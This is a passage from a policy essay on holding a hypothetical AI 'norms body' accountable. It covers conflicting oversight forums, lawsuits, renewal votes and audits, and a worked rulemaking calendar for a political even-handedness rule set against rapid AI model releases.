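An experiment supports part of Koppell's warning. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic scenarios. Both the number of forums and conflict between their demands affected how likely participants were to procrastinate or seek help, but conflict had the stronger effect. In the United States, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that federal agencies with more programs performed worse, largely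 because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. This evidence is indirect because it concerns conflicting tasks rather than conflicting overseers.

Christel Koop and Martin Lodge, in LSE's *Towards House-Trained Regulators?*, predict that a regulator answering to both ministers and parliament could become timid and gridlocked, or play one off against the other. Biela looked for regulators using conflicts between forums to gain freedom and found none. In only one relationship were forums unable to agree on what to do. But the forums he studied mostly trusted the regulators, and parties would probably have much less trust in a body that judges how AI describes them.

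The results are easier to reconcile if one separates demands for information from demands for decisions. Giving a court its reasons, an auditor its data and a committee its test results mainly takes a regulator staff time. But the regulator cannot satisfy both a committee chair who wants tariffs removed from the list and another who wants them kept, however many staff it has. The statute has to set the criteria for that decision and exclude the chairs' preferences from them.

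Scott later became more worried about the total burden, arguing that fragmented regulation leaves agencies with "too little power and too much accountability". A legislature should therefore ask what a new check would find that the existing ones would miss.

### Lawsuits, renewal votes and audits

Fear of litigation changes how a regulator writes its reasons, which every other forum also reads. Scott reports that OFTEL, Britain's telecommunications regulator before Ofcom, often asked barristers how to draft its policies so that they would be "judge-proof". Such advice can catch mistakes, but it can also produce hundreds of pages answering every possible objection, and a committee member with an hour to prepare may not find the two or three judgements that decided the matter. A norms body should have to open its statement of reasons with a few pages on the choices it found hardest, and the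 statute should make clear that judges will read those pages together with the full document.

A regulator that wins in court can also use the ruling to deflect legislators' questions at a hearing. BT, the former state telephone monopoly, sued OFTEL over new powers to police unfair competition and lost. When the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee then suggested that the regulator would be "prosecutor, judge and jury", its head answered that "the people who matter, the judges, have denied all of that". But the court had decided only whether the powers were lawful, so the committee could still ask whether OFTEL should have them. If the norms body won a lawsuit over its 10% threshold, its chair should still have to explain to legislators why 10% was a sensible choice.

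A coming renewal vote probably makes a regulator less candid with its auditors. The studies above did not measure this, but a regulator facing a vote has more reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose the norms body discovers that its scorers have been too lenient towards answers that favour the government. In an ordinary year, admitting this would cause it one unit of political trouble. If it hides the fault, auditors have a 30% chance of finding it, and the exposed cover-up would cause ten units of trouble. Hiding the fault would therefore cause three units on average, so the body does better to admit it.

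Shortly before the vote, admitting a fault might do the regulator four units of harm, because a hostile chair could use the admission to delay renewal, and concealment would then look less harmful. If the auditors could read the raw scores and had a 50% chance of finding the fault, the expected harm from concealment would rise to five units, and the regulator would again do better to admit the fault. A cover-up would probably also do the regulator more harm if it were discovered just before a vote, which reduces the temptation. The danger is greatest when the regulator expects the vote to be over before anyone finds out, so auditors need direct access to data and enough time to report before the vote.

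Published audits, by contrast, mostly help the other tools. Scott describes how prison inspectors' findings gave prisoners' lawyers better evidence, while court rulings clarified the standards for how prisons should treat people. In Germany, the Monopolies Commission, an expert body, reports on the telecommunications regulator, and Biela found that both ministers and legislators relied on the Commission.

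A good audit would also change what legislators could ask about the even-handedness rule. Without one, a committee member can read out an AI answer about tariffs that annoyed them and demand an explanation. If an audit found that government supporters rate the answers as much fairer than before but opposition supporters do not, the member could ask what caused the difference. Members may still quote only the half of the finding that suits them, but their opponents will be able to quote the rest.

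### The even-handedness rule on a calendar

Public comment and court review take time. Suppose a US norms body published its draft rule on 1 July 2026, accepted comments for 60 days and took another 180 days to issue the final rule. If a developer sued at once and the court took a year to decide, the decision would come about 20 months after the draft was published.

| Step | Days taken | Total days | Date completed |
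|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the draft | – | 0 | 1 July 2026 |
| Receive comments | 60 | 60 | 30 August 2026 |
| Answer them and issue the final rule | 180 | 240 | 26 February 2027 |
| Defend the rule in court | 365 | 605 | 26 February 2028 |

This is an optimistic schedule for a controversial rule. It leaves out the testing before the draft, White House review and any appeal.

AI developers move much faster. The body might have based its draft on tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced that model's successor on 9 November, day 131, with the final rule still more than three months away. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and the testing company Artificial Analysis counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, which is shorter than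 the comment period. If Anthropic kept releasing a major version every five months, it would have released about three more by the time the court ruled.

The rule could still be up to date, because a duty to describe the main positions fairly applies to new models as well as old ones. Developers might also have to comply before day 605. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a rule, so this one could take effect around day 270 unless a judge blocked it.

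The evidence would become outdated much faster. Under *Chenery* and the record rule, judges in February 2028 would examine what the body knew a year earlier, including tests of models that few people still used. The body could test Fable 5.2 in November, but if it relied on the results, it might have to publish them and invite more comments. Doing this for every important model could delay the final rule indefinitely.

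The body could avoid this problem by consulting on its testing method and on evidence of a slant that recurs across several developers and model versions. It could then publish new scores every few months without amending the rule. If later models stopped urging positions on users altogether, the body would have to consider whether it still needed the rule.

### What interim rules would gain and risk

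An interim rule takes effect before consultation and expires on a set date unless the regulator replaces it through the ordinary procedure. If the norms body had issued one on 1 July 2026 with a 270-day limit, it would have covered the congressional elections that November. Commenters could also have described how assistants behaved under the rule instead of guessing how they would behave.

But a biased list would have covered the same elections. The body would also hear objections after committing itself in public, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that people at that point mostly defend what they have already said. If a court took a year to rule, an interim rule lasting 270 days would expire 95 days before the decision, so it would need an expedited hearing, like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. In the United States, the body would also need a legal ground for skipping advance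 consultation, and wanting to keep up with new models might not be enough.

The risk depends on what the interim rule requires. A rule requiring developers to keep older models available for testing, and to record how their assistants answer a published set of political questions, would preserve the baseline that auditors need. If it proved unnecessary, it would cost developers money but would not bias any assistant's answers. An interim list of contested topics could bias answers, so the list should go through the full procedure. The statute should also forbid the body from reissuing an interim rule when it expires, since China's "interim" measures have now lasted more than three years.

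### An order for using the tools

The same calendar can help decide when to use each tool. A rule that takes effect on day 270 and expires three years later would have to be renewed by day 1,365. Renewal would need another 240 days of consultation and drafting, so the body would have to publish its new draft by day 1,125.

| When | What happens | What the next step gains |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Testers record how current assistants answer | Evidence for the draft and a baseline for the audit |
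| Days 0–240 | The body consults and gives reasons | A record that a court can examine |
| Days 240–605 | A court hears any challenge | A settled meaning of compliance for auditors to measure |
| Days 605–900 | Auditors test the assistants and the list | Independent findings for legislators |
| Around day 950 | A committee questions the body about the audit | Public criticisms that the new draft must answer |
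| Days 1,125–1,365 | The body renews, changes or ends the rule | Fresh reasons, open to challenge again |

This leaves 520 days between the court's ruling and the new draft, enough time for an audit and a hearing even if each starts a few months late. If a judge suspends the rule during the lawsuit, the three years should start when the suspension ends, or the auditors will have little to measure.

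A body whose own renewal came up after 10 or 12 years would have gone through about three of these cycles by then. Legislators could compare several audits, so a chair looking for concessions would gain less from a single bad one, and the body would have less reason to hide it.

The order should apply only to routine scrutiny. If someone leaks an email in which the president's staff ask the body to drop tariffs from the list, the committee should question the chair that week, even if the auditors have not finished.
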